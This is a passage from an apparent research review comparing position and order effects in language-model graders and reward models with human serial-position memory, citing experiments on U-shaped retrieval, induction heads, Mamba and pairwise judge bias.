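Two other explanations for the rise do not involve memory loss. One is that judges compare each performer with earlier ones and give extra weight to the new features. In a contest between good singers, those features are mostly strengths, so later singers gain. The other is that judges avoid extreme scores until they know what range to expect. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that this makes an early slot bad for strong performers and good for weak ones.

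Sometimes earlier candidates have the advantage. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges on the television contest *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish in blind tastings. In 2009 Antonia Mantonakis and colleagues gave people between two and five samples of the same wine without telling them the samples were identical. The tasters tended to prefer the first sample, and on longer sequences the more knowledgeable tasters also favoured the last.

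Judges can also be influenced by the candidate just before the current one, wherever the pair stands in the sequence. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 randomly distributed essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. After controlling for the student's other marks, they found that an essay received 1.79 more points out of 20 when the rater's previous nine scores were all high than when none were. Runs of nine high scores were rare, but even four high scores among the previous nine, rather than one, added 0.59 points. The effect varied greatly between raters and was smaller among those with more experience. A rater who becomes more lenient for an hour would produce some of the same pattern, so these figures may overstate the influence of earlier essays.

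Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013) found a similar pull towards the previous item when people rated faces (*Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*). The correlation between neighbouring ratings was 0.15 to 0.18, and faces further back had little or no influence.

Confounds can create an order effect or hide one. In *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, Kramer (2017) studied 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Scores fell as each event went on, with correlations of −0.27 to −0.47. But the rules put the easiest dives in the first two rounds, and divers make more mistakes on hard dives. Once Kramer controlled for difficulty, the correlations shrank to between −0.18 and 0.06.

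The same confound made it look as if a good dive raised the score of the next pair of divers. Within single rounds, Kramer found instead that divers scored lower after a strong pair and higher after a weak one in six of the eight events, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.36. Some of this is probably an artefact. Each round has only eight dives, and when eight scores appear in a random order, the expected correlation between neighbours is about −0.14 even without bias, because a high score leaves fewer high scores to follow it. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round, so any chance alternation of strong and weak pairs would have recurred each time.

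Reordering a long list of candidates for a grader also changes which candidates are next to each other. Showing the list in only two orders would not separate the effect of a candidate's position from the effect of the candidate just before it.

### Six predictions for graders

Evidence from humans only partly supports the assumption that candidates influence a verdict more when they are easier to retrieve. Under that assumption, theories of memory make six predictions.

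1. In a long list of good candidates, those in the middle lose. This follows from the serial position curve, which both the two-store theory and the context maintenance and retrieval model predict. Among poor candidates, the middle ones should gain instead, because their faults are harder to retrieve. Human contests offer only limited support, since most of those described here favoured one end of the sequence rather than both.

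2. The order of two short answers has little effect. This follows from theories of limited capacity, such as Cowan's estimate of about four chunks, and from the almost perfect recall of two-word lists. The belief-adjustment model disagrees, because it predicts an order effect from just two pieces of mixed evidence. The prediction is weaker for long answers. Dreben and colleagues found U-shaped recall with only four items, although four-word lists give a flat curve.

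3. Text placed between the last candidate and the verdict removes the advantage of the last candidate but not that of the first. This follows from the two-store theory, in which new material displaces the last items from the short-term store. Aldrovandi and colleagues found this pattern in human ratings. Retrieved-context theory adds that putting similar text between the candidates as well should restore much of the last one's advantage.

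4. Longer lists strengthen the effect. This also follows from limited capacity, since a short list fits in the short-term store and a long one does not. The retrieved-context models agree, because more items compete for recall. In people the recency effect outgrows the primacy effect as lists get longer, so the last candidates should gain most. If the first candidates gained most instead, declining attention would be a better explanation.

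5. Among good candidates the later ones gain, and among poor ones the earlier ones gain. This prediction comes from Li and Epley (2009) and follows from theories in which memories fade: the strengths or faults of the latest candidate are the freshest. Unkelbach and Memmert expect the same pattern because judges avoid extreme scores early on, so finding it would not be enough to show that memory is the cause. A grader that gives only one verdict at the end would provide a better test, because it gives no early scores.

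6. Scoring each candidate as it is read weakens the effect. This follows from Hastie and Park's distinction, because a grader with a score for every candidate can compare the scores without retrieving the candidates themselves. The contest results count against it in people, since later singers had an advantage at both Eurovision and New Wave even when judges scored each song immediately.

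## Do language models recall lists the way people do?

Language models recall lists much as people do in some tests but very differently in others. Many models find a fact in a long text most easily when it is near the beginning or the end. On short lists, they make almost no errors at any position, and on long lists they often confuse similar items rather than forget them.

### The first U-shaped curves

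The U-shaped curves that prompted the comparison with human memory differed a lot between models. The table shows how often three models answered correctly in Liu and colleagues' 20-passage experiment for each position of the passage containing the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
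| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by up to 22 percentage points in the middle, but that of Anthropic's Claude-1.3 fell by only about 4. LongChat-13B, an open model, had a large primacy effect and hardly any recency effect. People, by contrast, recall the last words better than the first on lists of this length. Claude-1.3 also scored almost perfectly when looking up random codes in lists of up to 300 pairs, so not every model had this weakness, even in 2023.

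Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, used a design closer to that of a memory experiment. GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, was given up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some unrelated text, and then had to complete "Paul has a". Its accuracy was U-shaped across positions in the list, and longer lists hardly changed accuracy on the first two or three facts.

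Janik also varied the text between the list and the question. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" many times lowered accuracy slowly, whereas ten new facts about the same people lowered it much more and removed the recency effect. This resembles Glanzer and Cunitz's finding that counting aloud removed the recency effect. But GPT-J did badly when the question came soon after the list, and it improved as Janik inserted up to about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty". The short-term store account predicts the opposite, because recall should be best before anything displaces the last items.

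Model size also mattered, but not consistently. The smallest Pythia model that Janik tested had a primacy effect but no recency effect, while the smallest Llama 2 model that Liu and colleagues tested had a recency effect and almost no primacy effect.

### Retrieval in newer models

Later studies disagreed about whether the U-shape existed. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, traced the disagreement to prompt length. Studies with prompts under 6,000 tokens had usually found the U-shape, while one with about 100,000 tokens had not. Veseli and colleagues therefore measured length as a share of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in.

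In one study, six open models answered yes-or-no questions about a short passage placed at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. The models' context windows ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the prompts filled between 6% and 100% of them. When prompts filled up to about half of the window, accuracy followed a U-shape, with its lowest point in the middle. In longer prompts, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up, so the models did best when the passage was closest to the question.

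People's recall also shifts towards the end of a list as it grows, but within about 15 words rather than over thousands of tokens. Many grading prompts are too short to produce this shift in models. A prompt of 3,000 tokens fills about 2% of a 128,000-token window, less than the smallest share Veseli and colleagues tested.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, given prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, had the most difficulty retrieving a sentence placed 30% to 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts greatly reduced this weakness, so the architecture alone does not determine how severe it is.

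In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a harder task. Each model had to solve a school maths problem placed either in the middle or at the end of a long text. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems when the rest of the text, about 64,000 tokens, was other maths problems with worked solutions.

| Company | Older model | End | Middle | Newer model | End | Middle |
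|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 98% | 92% | Kimi K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

Three of the four newer models had almost no trouble with the middle. But when the surrounding problems came without solutions, all four did worse in the middle than at the end, by 16 to 56 percentage points depending on the model and text length. Three of the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed almost no drop with ordinary prose at any length.

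Many of these errors look like confusion between problems. Among the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. A model given dozens of unanswered problems may solve the wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this could explain their results. They also did not test problems at the beginning of the text, so they cannot distinguish a U-shape from a slope. The tests with similar problems are still the most relevant to graders, because the candidates in a grading prompt usually answer the same question.

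Position may matter less when the model doesn't have to look anything up. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in a coding agent's adherence to a rule across five positions in its instructions, although the results are also consistent with a small U-shaped effect.

### Classic memory experiments on GPT-4.1

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a wider set of classic memory experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two small open models. In several of them, the model read facts of the form "The lawyer is in the park" and then answered yes-or-no questions about those facts and about false recombinations of them.

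| Effect in people | Result in GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Longer lists are harder to recall | Recognition declined somewhat between 32 and 40 facts |
| Repeating one item does not harm recognition of the others | Same result |
| Facts that share a person or place are harder to tell apart (the fan effect) | Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one |
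| Real words are easier to remember than nonsense words | Nonsense lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8% |
| People "remember" unseen words that are related to the list | The model accepted 11.4% of such words and 5.3% of other unseen words |
| People recall the first and last items best | No effect of position on 12-word lists |

Some of these similarities are weak. The false-memory effect was small, and the two open models rejected every related word. GPT-4.1 did worse on longer lists, and here it arguably differs from people, because list length has little or no effect on human recognition once experimenters control for attention and the delay before the test.

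The flat curve on 12-word lists is also hard to interpret, because perfect recognition leaves no room for a difference between positions. The human curve in the comparison came from recall, and people have flatter curves in recognition tests too.

### Is there a limit of a few chunks?

Models can retain far more than four or seven items from a prompt. In another experiment from the same study, GPT-4.1 read 980 pairs of invented object and location names. When each name appeared in 20 pairs instead of one, the model recognized 99% of the studied pairs, up from 97%, but its acceptance of false pairs rose from 17% to 53%. It also accepted more false pairs as the test went on, rising from 13% to 65% while earlier questions accumulated in the prompt. The model still had access to the names but became less able to tell which belonged together. A grader making the same kind of error would credit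 one answer with a point made in another.

Models can also exceed the human range when they have to reproduce a list in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) showed models several lists of 14 random letters, each followed by a copy, and had them copy a new list. Small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 followed a letter with the correct next one 98% and 97% of the time, but two other models did not reliably learn the task. Miller's estimate for people was about seven items. However, the list stays in the model's prompt, so a fairer comparison would be a person copying letters from a page.

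Tests of working memory often require people to update information as well as hold it, and some models are worse at updating. One of Veseli and colleagues' tasks described the contents of two boxes and then two changes, such as moving everything from one box to the other. Even without irrelevant text, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 60% of yes-or-no questions about the outcome correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It answered every question about a single stated step correctly, so it could find the information it needed. Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size, reached 88% on the outcomes, a gain that a fixed limit on the number of chunks would not explain.

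The predictions that order has little effect on graders with two short answers, and that longer lists strengthen the effect, both depend on a small memory store. These experiments give little evidence that language models have one. If longer lists do make graders more biased, the cause is more likely to be confusion between similar candidates than a full store.

### Induction heads and retrieved context

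Researchers have also compared human memory with the mechanisms inside language models. Each layer of a model contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. Some are induction heads. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head finds the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to write that token again. If the prompt contains *boat, lamp, pear* and later *lamp*, an induction head raises the probability of *pear*.

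In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) argue that one version of this mechanism resembles the context maintenance and retrieval model. At the second *lamp*, a head in an earlier layer finds the first *lamp* and passes on its position, 2. A head in a later layer then finds the token at position 3 and copies it. The memory model uses context instead of position, so the context that *lamp* brings back cues *pear*.

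The mathematics is similar too. When a word with the vector w returns, the memory model retrieves

Σᵢ (fᵢ · w) tᵢ₋₁

Here fᵢ is the vector for the ith word on the list, tᵢ₋₁ is the context just before that word, and the product fᵢ · w measures how similar the two words are. The result is a mix of past contexts in which the contexts of the most similar words count most. Attention also computes a mix weighted by similarity, but it rescales the similarities first. To keep track of order, the memory model builds each context from the one before, whereas the language model has information about all the positions at once.

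Ji-An and colleagues tested the resemblance by giving 12 models repeated sequences of random tokens. They recorded how each attention head scored tokens at different distances from the earlier occurrence of the current token. Induction heads scored nearby tokens higher than distant ones and favoured later tokens over earlier ones, which matches how people move between neighbouring words in recall. The memory model fitted the top induction heads with an average squared error of 0.05 to 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. In most of the models they tested, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted the memory model made the language model worse at using earlier text than removing random heads did.

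These fits describe the scores inside the heads, which can look different from the model's output. Attention converts scores into weights exponentially, so a score 3 points higher produces about 20 times the weight. A gradual slope in the scores can therefore become a sharp peak in the weights. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they removed may matter for reasons other than their resemblance to human memory.

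### A peak on the next word

Bajaj and colleagues looked at the output and found a much sharper pattern than in people. They showed models 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of each word coming next, averaged over 5,000 shuffled lists. Most of the models had a single peak at the word that had originally followed the repeated one, without the gradual decline on either side that people show in free recall. The rest of the curve was nearly flat, apart from a slight rise at the end of the list in some models, and there was no primacy effect.

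The four model families also differed. Qwen and Google's Gemma had the peak both before and after instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Mistral tended to repeat the same word before tuning and had the peak only after it. Llama's curve was almost flat in both versions.

Bajaj and colleagues then disabled attention heads to see whether induction heads caused the peak. The table shows the probability of the next word in the instruction-tuned models. The random heads came from outside the 300 that behaved most like induction heads.

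| Model | 1 random head removed | 100 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.37% | 6.87% | 1.42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.54% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50% | 1.44% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.06% |

Removing induction heads shrank the peak in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, while removing random heads made it larger. This is good evidence that induction heads help produce the peak. The exception was Gemma without instruction tuning, where removing 100 random heads also cut the next-word probability, from 7.1% to 0.5%.

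All of these probabilities are low, probably because the prompt included no instruction to recall the list. Llama had almost no peak here, but it could retrieve items in order after seeing examples, copying the 14-letter lists nearly perfectly. Its rate of moving to the correct next letter fell to 28% when Bajaj and colleagues removed 50 induction heads, compared with 90% when they removed 50 random heads.

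The memory model can also produce a sharp peak, which could be used to defend the analogy. If β in the drift equation is 1, ρ is 0 and the context contains only the latest word. Each word then cues the one after it, and Ji-An and colleagues show that the memory model recalls the list in exact order. But this setting removes the gradual drift that is the model's explanation for recency in people.

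Even if language models recalled lists much as people do, that would not be enough to explain position bias in a grader. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence after a repeated word, but this does not by itself favor the first or last candidate.

### A U-shaped curve without attention

Mamba is a family of language models that work without attention. A Mamba model reads from left to right and keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, which it updates at every token. In simplified form, each component of the state follows the rule

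hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ

Here hₜ is the component after token t and xₜ is the new input. The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value is kept, and bₜ sets how much of the input is added. The rule has the same form as Howard and Kahana's drift equation. A Mamba model cannot look back at the text, so in this respect it is closer than most language models to a person in a recall experiment.

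*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* tested Falcon Mamba 7B by giving it lists of 8 to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asking it to complete "Mike likes". Accuracy was U-shaped across list positions. The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact used the same verb, which is another sign that similar items interfere with one another.

The recency effect follows from the update rule. If a is 0.9, a token's contribution shrinks to 35% of its original size after ten more tokens. When the researchers put random words between the list and the question, accuracy fell at every position, but most for the last facts. The two-store theory also predicts the largest loss for the last facts.

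The primacy effect depended on components that decay very slowly. If a is 0.999, for example, 90% of a token's contribution remains after 100 more tokens. Disrupting these components while the model read the first fact sharply reduced its recall of that fact, but disrupting the same number of random components had little effect. The researchers compare the slow components to a long-term store, but they found no equivalent of the rehearsal that supports primacy in people. The model may also recall the first facts better because they enter an empty state. When the researchers filled the state of one layer with random numbers before the list began, recall of the middle facts improved and the curve became flatter.

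Janik suggested that language models learn the U-shaped curve from the way people write, and noted that an equally capable model with a different architecture would help to test this idea. Mamba has a different architecture and still produces the curve, which fits the suggestion. But Mamba was also trained on human text and processes it from left to right, so either or both could produce the curve. Models trained from scratch on recall tasks, without human text, offer a better test.

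## Which order effects appear when models compare two answers?

Most models that compare two answers sometimes change their verdict when the answers swap places. Some strongly favour the first position, a few favour the second, and several of the best judges show almost no preference for either on ordinary questions. One model favours the first position in one study and the second in another. A theory of memory that always favours early items, or always favours late ones, cannot explain this variation.

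### Measurements from judges

Shi and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of judges. They gave 15 judges answers that about 40 models had written for 22 tasks from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and DevBench, which covers software development. They collected more than 150,000 evaluations of pairs and longer lists. Chance could not account for the position bias, which differed widely between judges and between tasks. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the answers and other parts of the prompt.

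*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and, without explaining its choices, picked a winner or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. On average, judges picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of these decisions, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In another 16%, they declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. The remaining 64.8% of verdicts didn't change with the order. Each judge answered only once per order, so some of the changes are probably due to chance.

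Position bias differed sharply between judges, which the average does not show. Mikhailov and colleagues' position score counts a win for the first slot as 1, a win for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. The five judges that agreed best with human annotators had average scores between −0.07 and 0.01. The other seven favoured the first slot, with scores from 0.13 to 0.48. Part of this link between position bias and lower agreement is automatic, because a judge that chooses by position will disagree with people more often.

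The position bias also depended on the criterion. The average position score was 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness, although each judge gave both verdicts in a single reply about the same two answers. If the first answer won because the model could retrieve it more easily, it should have had a similar advantage on both criteria. But judges would also show a smaller bias on naturalness if they declared more ties there, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive evidence against that explanation.

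*BayesJudge* uses a statistical model to separate a judge's view of two answers from its preference for a slot. Suppose the judge compares answers X and Y. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that it picks X is

2θ + 2β when X comes first, and 2θ − 2β when X comes second.

θ measures how much better the judge considers X, and β measures how much the judge favors the first slot. Adding the two expressions and dividing by 4 gives θ, while subtracting one from the other and dividing by 4 gives β. Using only one order gives one equation with two unknowns, so a strong preference for X could come from its quality or its position. In practice, the judges reply with letters rather than odds, so the method has to estimate β from many pairs.

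The researchers applied this to three judges that compared summaries and replied with a single letter. The estimated β was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (statistically indistinguishable from zero), −0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries are equally good, θ is zero and the odds in favour of the second slot are e^(−2β). The three judges should therefore pick the second summary about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively, when they do not declare a tie.

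*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tested judges on 250 pairs of mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One proof in each pair was correct and the other was flawed, so the right verdict did not depend on taste. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 69.7% and 58.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but these results show that flagship models from late 2025 still clearly favored the first answer.

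These accuracies also show how often a judge chose the same slot in both orders. Claude Opus 4.5 was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs. Subtracting this from 85.0% gives the 25.2% of pairs on which it chose the first slot both times, and subtracting it from 69.7% gives the 9.9% on which it chose the second. The table uses the same calculation for the other judges of proofs. For summaries, it gives numbers of pairs instead of percentages.

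| Judge | Material | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General answers | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General answers | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General answers | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General answers | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General answers | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | General answers | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summaries | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
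| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summaries | 1 pair | 794 pairs |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Formal proofs | 85.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Formal proofs | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formal proofs | 30.0% | 18.9% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | Formal proofs | 1.2% | 26.4% |

Models from the same company can favour different positions. Of the three Anthropic judges, one favours the first answer, one favours the second and one favours neither, although each judged different material. Models with specialist training also differ. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, trained to write proofs, nearly always picked the first answer, while RISE-Judge-7B, trained to judge, favoured the second.

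The percentages for proofs include a lot of chance variation, because Ulusan and colleagues had the judges generate their answers with some randomness. GPT-5.2 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 51.3% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Chance should produce roughly as many reversals favoring one slot as the other, so the difference between the two columns measures the lean toward one slot better than their sum does. The difference is 11 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.5.

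GPT-4o-mini favored different slots on different tasks. When it judged pairs of general answers in both orders, it chose the first slot both times about three times as often as it chose the second slot both times. With summaries, it chose the second slot both times ten times as often as the first. Yagubyan also found that this model preferred the first slot on 21 of 29 tasks, but that evidence is weak because Yagubyan describes shuffling the order between trials, yet treats answer A as if it always came first.

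The studies of GPT-4o-mini differ in material and prompts, and OpenAI may have updated the model between them, so it is unclear why the position bias reversed. The number of candidates cannot explain the reversal, because the model compared two each time. In human free recall, by contrast, the stronger advantage shifts from the first items to the last as the list gets longer.

### Evidence that position bias is negligible

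Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, concludes that position bias is now negligible. Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed them to declare a tie. For every judge, the first slot's share of wins exceeded the second's by at most 0.04. Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning has removed the bias that earlier studies found.

Formatting had a much larger effect than order. When two answers had the same content but only one used headings, bullets and bold text, the judges preferred the formatted one by a margin of 0.10 to 0.76. Easier reading probably doesn't fully explain this preference, because in a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If these results hold more widely, formatting is a bigger concern than order when comparing two models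 that format their answers differently.

Studies disagree about position bias less than they seem to. Like Soumik, Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no lean toward either position in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also found almost no position bias in Llama 3.3 70B, but in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, that model chose the first slot in both orders on 14.5% of decisions and the second slot in both orders on 1.5%. Better instruction tuning can't explain this difference, because both studies tested the same model.

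The choice of test is a more likely explanation. A judge given two identical answers only has to detect the match and declare a tie, but when the answers differ it has to weigh their strengths, and their order may affect the result. A judge could therefore pass the test with identical answers and still favour one position in ordinary comparisons.

Soumik's results on 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench support this explanation. In one method, each model judged every pair in both orders, and disagreement between the two verdicts counted as a tie. Compared with a single verdict, this raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o, from 4% to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik calls these reversals position sensitivity rather than bias, since they could favour both slots equally.

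With a single verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 214 times and the second 174 times. Requiring the same verdict in both orders removed 34 of the first answer's wins but only 8 of the second's. For all five judges, the first answer lost more wins than the second, by between 7 and 26 pairs. This calculation is rough because it assumes that each judge would have given the same first verdict under both methods. Still, it suggests a modest preference for the first answer that the comparisons of identical answers did not reveal.

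### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so swapping two candidates can't change which one wins. This perfect position consistency comes from the design rather than from good training, so a scalar model with random weights would have it too, although its scores would be useless.

Grading answers separately can make judges less accurate. Ulusan and colleagues also asked their judges to mark each proof on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct proof the higher mark in 70.1% of pairs, but when it compared the proofs directly, it was right 77.4% of the time, averaged over the two orders. GPT-5.2 was right 48.9% of the time with separate marks and 64.2% with direct comparison. Some of the gap arises because equal marks counted as failures. Scalar reward models can give finer scores than these prompted judges, so they rarely produce ties.

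The position of text within a single response could still affect a scalar model's score. Such models usually compute the score from the last token's vector, which can draw on the whole response. An error in the first sentence can affect the vectors of more tokens than an error in the last sentence, but the last token may draw more heavily on the text just before it. If scalar models follow the human serial position curve, errors in the middle should have the least influence.

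Researchers could test whether an error's position affects the score by moving the same error to different places in a response. The minimally altered proofs in FormalRewardBench come close to this, but Ulusan and colleagues report accuracy by type of error, not by position. So there is no good reason yet to expect either an advantage for early errors or a U-shaped curve.

### Generative reward models

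Generative reward models that compare two responses in one prompt can be as biased as any other judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them with the responses in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with the order shuffled. Two of the models, Rubric-RM and the paper's own Rubric-ARM, write a list of criteria before they judge.

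The table shows accuracy on PPE-IFEval, which tests whether a grader can tell which response follows precise instructions. The last column gives the largest difference between the three arrangements, averaged over six tests.

| Reward model | One order | The reverse order | Average difference on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 22.1 points |
| RM-R1-7B (based on a DeepSeek model) | 52.8% | 54.7% | 6.2 points |
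| RM-R1-7B (based on Qwen 2.5) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 4.6 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's accuracy changed by 46.2 percentage points when the order of the responses changed, so at least 46% of its verdicts changed too. With shuffled responses, it scored 51.0%. The model was mostly choosing by position, but random guessing would give almost exactly the same shuffled score. On ordinary chat responses, the difference between orders was only 8.2 points.

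We can't tell from these figures which slot RRM-7B preferred, because that depends on where the better responses were. Let q be the share of pairs in which the better response came first in the original order, and let f and s again be the shares in which the first and second slots win twice. If f and s do not depend on where the better response is, the difference in accuracy between the two orders is

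(2q − 1)(f − s)

The difference equals f − s if the better response always came first (q = 1), but it is zero if the better responses were split evenly between the two slots (q = 1/2), however biased the model is. On this assumption, RRM-7B's true lean is therefore at least 46 points. A small difference is reassuring only if the better responses were mostly in one slot. Rubric-ARM's small differences on all six tests are still encouraging, and Xu and colleagues credit them partly to shuffling the responses during training.

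### What a biased reward does to the trained model

The effect of a biased reward depends on how the developer arranges the comparisons. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several responses to a prompt, and the grader compares each with a reference response. Let d be how much better the grader rates the new response than the reference, before it adds a bonus b to whichever response comes first. The new response earns a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

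| Quality of the new response | Always first | Always second | Random order | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better (d above b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close to the reference (d between −b and b) | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 by chance | 0.5 |
| Clearly worse (d below −b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the new response always comes first, it gets the full reward as soon as it is almost as good as the reference, so further improvement doesn't raise the reward. A response that always comes second has to be clearly better to get any reward, which may happen so rarely early in training that the model has little to learn from.

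Random order treats both responses fairly on average but adds noise. Two equally good responses can receive different rewards only because of their order, and training will then reinforce whatever distinguishes the one with the higher reward. Xu and colleagues therefore run the grader in both orders and average the results. This removes the noise from random ordering, but a slightly better response still earns no more than a slightly worse one.

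Developers also use graders to label pairs of responses as training data. A fixed order is most dangerous when it is linked to the source of the responses. Suppose, as before, that a judge sees each pair in both orders and picks the first slot both times on 25% of pairs and the second slot both times on 5%. If one model's answers always come first and are as good as its rival's, those answers win 60% of the comparisons. A model trained on these labels will tend to imitate the answers in the first slot.

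Randomizing the order removes this advantage, but position still determines 30% of the labels. About half of these labels favor the worse answer, so about 15% of all labels are wrong even if the grader is right about every other pair. When Xu and colleagues label pairs this way, they keep only the pairs for which the grader prefers the same response in both orders.

A formatting bias like the one Soumik measured teaches a model in training a habit, such as writing more headings and bullets. The model cannot learn to come first, because it does not choose its slot, so position bias mainly weakens the training signal unless slots are linked to sources.

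This analysis is theoretical, and direct evidence is scarce. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different reward models. The model's average score on tests of instruction following and human preference rose from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM is less sensitive to order, but it is also more accurate overall, so the extra gain may have nothing to do with position. A cleaner experiment would use the same grader for both copies and change only the order of the responses.

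### Two short answers

Mikhailov and colleagues found larger order effects in most of their judges than theories of limited memory capacity predict for two short answers. The answers averaged about 220 words, so a pair takes up very little of a modern model's context window. Yet Qwen2.5-7B picked the first slot both times in almost half of the decisions for which it gave readable verdicts in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second slot even more strongly than Qwen favored the first, and it was judging summaries of news articles, which are usually shorter than 220 words.

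Shi and colleagues found that answer length had only a weak influence on the bias. This is evidence against defending the prediction on the grounds that two answers might overload a small memory store, since even 220 words contain many more than four chunks. If overload caused the bias, longer answers should make it considerably worse. The five judges with almost no bias fit the prediction, but they may simply be better at comparing answers.

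Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model fits better here because it predicts an order effect with just two pieces of mixed evidence. The effect can go in either direction, depending on whether a grader updates its opinion while reading or only at the end. GPT-4o-mini might therefore have updated at different points when judging general answers and summaries, but these studies don't show when any judge updated its opinion.

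### Text between the answers and the verdict

If graders behave like people who count aloud after hearing a list, adding text between the second answer and the verdict should reduce wins only for the answer in the second slot.

The prompt in *BayesJudge* ended with the second summary, and the judges had to reply immediately with a letter. All three favoured the second position, at least slightly, as the prediction implies for a prompt with no intervening text. But Mikhailov and colleagues also asked for verdicts without explanations, and most of their judges favoured the first position. GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both studies and favoured opposite positions, so the absence of reasoning alone cannot produce a preference for the latest answer.

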